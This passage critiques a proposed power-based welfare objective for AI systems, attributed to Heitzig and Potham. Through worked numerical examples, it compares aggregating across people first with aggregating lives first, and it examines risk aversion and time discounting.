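Suppose there is only one moment, η is 1, and power will be either 3 bits or 0 with equal chances. At ρ (rho) = 0.5, this gamble is as good as a guaranteed 1.13 bits. The equivalent falls to 0.83 bits at ρ = 1 and 0.49 at ρ = 2, and it approaches the average of 1.5 as ρ approaches 0. Some caution seems right, since a person who ends up with no choice is little helped by the 3 bits she might have had. But with a large ρ, the system would give up a good chance of many options to secure barely more than one option.

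Only ρ = 1 lets a program compute L step by step from the values of the next states. This is a practical advantage, but choosing ρ = 1 is also a moral judgment. With η = 1 and no discounting, it gives a coin toss between two good days and two bad ones the same score, −0.17, as one good day and one bad day for certain. The certain mixture scores better than the coin toss at any higher ρ and worse at any lower ρ. Most people would probably prefer the mixture, because it guarantees one good day. A town that shares this preference should treat ρ = 1 as an approximation.

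### People first or lives first

Combining across people first and then across moments hides who is badly off. Suppose that in one town Ana and Ben take turns over two periods, one having 3 bits while the other has 0. In another town, Ana has 3 bits in both periods and Ben has 0 in both. The two towns have the same distribution at every moment, so P is the same for both, whatever the values of η and ρ.

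Heitzig and Potham describe the other order in an appendix. It first combines each person's moments, and the chances she faces, into a lifetime figure:

L_h = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵘ 2^(−ηIᵤ))^ρ], where Iᵤ is her own power after u steps.

It then combines people using P's formula, with L_h in place of I. The table sets ξ = 2, η = 1 and ρ = 1 and omits discounting. T6 excludes a γ of exactly 1, but a γ very close to 1 gives almost the same figures. Only scores in the same column are comparable.

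| Case | People first | Lives first |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben alternate | −1.02 | −1.34 |
| Ana always has 3 bits, Ben always has 0 | −1.02 | −2.02 |
| Both have 3 bits, then both have 0 | −1.02 | −1.34 |

For alternation, each life contains one term of 1/8 and one of 1, which add up to 1.125. Squaring this sum for ξ = 2 and adding the squares for the two people gives 2.53, and −log₂ 2.53 = −1.34. With permanent inequality, the sums are 0.25 for Ana and 2 for Ben. Their squares add up to 4.06, and −log₂ 4.06 = −2.02.

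Changing the order doesn't always help Ben. At ρ = 1, the comparison depends on whether ξ is above or below 1, whatever η is. At ξ = 1, alternation and permanent inequality tie. At ξ = 0.5, lives first gives alternation −1.08 and permanent inequality −0.94, so permanent inequality ranks higher. Anyone who adopts this order to protect people from lifelong disadvantage therefore needs a ξ above 1, or more generally a product of ξ and ρ above 1.

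Without discounting, Lives first also fails to distinguish taking turns from a shared slump. The slump may well be worse, because when Ana and Ben both lack options, neither can help the other. People first can rank the slump lower if η is above 1. At η = 2, it gives −1.04 for taking turns and −2.00 for the slump.

Chance raises a similar problem. Suppose a coin toss before the first period decides which of the two gets 3 bits permanently. "People first" scores this the same as giving the 3 bits to Ana outright, so the fairness of the toss doesn't improve the score. "Lives first" scores it at −1.34, the same as if they took turns. That seems too high, since one of them will still have no options for their whole life. Once the coin has landed, the score drops to −2.02, so a system that reconsidered at each step would choose to toss again.

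Heitzig and Potham give four reasons for putting people first, which they call mostly pragmatic:

- It yields a figure for power at the present moment, which helps in comparing generations or in comparing humanity with AI.
- At ρ = 1, each moment's term can serve as a reward, so standard learning methods might find a good policy.
- A designer could use P and L to limit what an assistant may do for its current user. For example, the assistant might take an action only if the expected future was at least as good as today's power lasting forever.
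- Economists commonly use this order for long-term questions such as growth and climate, although welfare philosophers more often put lives first.

These are good reasons to compute P, but they don't show that permanent inequality is no worse than taking turns. The best argument for lives first is that a person can make up for a bad year with a good one of her own, while Ana's good years do nothing for Ben. That argument is weaker when the bad year is very bad. Someone who couldn't reach a doctor in an emergency gains little from having ten destinations later.

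Lives first also needs a rule for people who die or aren't born yet. Since each moment adds to the sum, a short life at 3 bits scores higher than a long one at 3 bits. Counting every moment after a death as 0 bits fixes this, as long as all the sums run to the same date. For a town, the simplest approach is probably to calculate P and record who has been short of options and for how long.

### Discounting later people's options

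The factor γ sets how much weight the system gives to power in the far future. At 0.99 per year, power a century from now gets 37% of the weight of power this year, and at 0.95 it gets 0.6%. Even at γ = 0, the future has some weight, because today's power already includes goals that people can attain later.

T6 simply assumes that earlier power is better. This is difficult to reconcile with P1, under which it doesn't matter who has which amount of power at a given moment. If Ana's name is no reason to give her more weight than Ben, it is hard to see why her date of birth should be. Heitzig and Potham cite Frank Ramsey's 1928 work on saving as an example of discounted evaluation, but Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments ethically indefensible.

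One common defence of discounting is that later people may never exist or that our plans for them may fail. This is a reason to use probabilities, and L already averages over possible histories. Discounting for these risks as well would count them twice, unless the world model leaves them out.

A better defence is that without discounting, small gains that last long enough can justify losing almost everything now. At η = 1, cutting P from 3 to 0 for one year adds 0.875 to the sum inside the logarithm. Raising P from 3 to 3.1 subtracts about 0.0084 a year, so without discounting, 105 years of that improvement would justify the cut. At γ = 0.99, even an endless improvement starting next year would not quite justify it.

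But a discount that protects the present also weakens protection against irreversible loss. In the meadow example, next year's values are multiplied by γ, so waiting is worth 5γ and building now is worth 2 + γ. Waiting is better only if γ is above one half. This condition is easy to meet over a single year. But if 25 years separate the two decisions, discounting by 3% a year reduces γ to 0.47, and the town should build now.

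Heitzig and Potham claim that their system would still avoid disempowering people in the far future, because a delay subtracts the same amount from the score of every action. This is not true, because the years in between also add to the sum. Suppose η is 1 and an action would cut P permanently from 3 to 0. An immediate cut lowers L by 3 bits. A cut after a century at P = 3 lowers L by 1.83 bits at γ = 0.99 and by only 0.06 at γ = 0.95. A system that chooses actions in proportion to 2^L would avoid the immediate loss by odds of 8 to 1, but the delayed one at γ = 0.95 by only 1.04 to 1.

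A town could protect its current residents without giving later people less weight by setting a minimum that no plan may take from those residents and keeping γ close to 1 for everything above it. Combining each life first would also allow a separate discount within lives, which Heitzig and Potham suggest basing on life expectancy. If this discount started at each person's birth, Ana's old age could count for less than her youth without a child born in 2100 counting for less than Ana.
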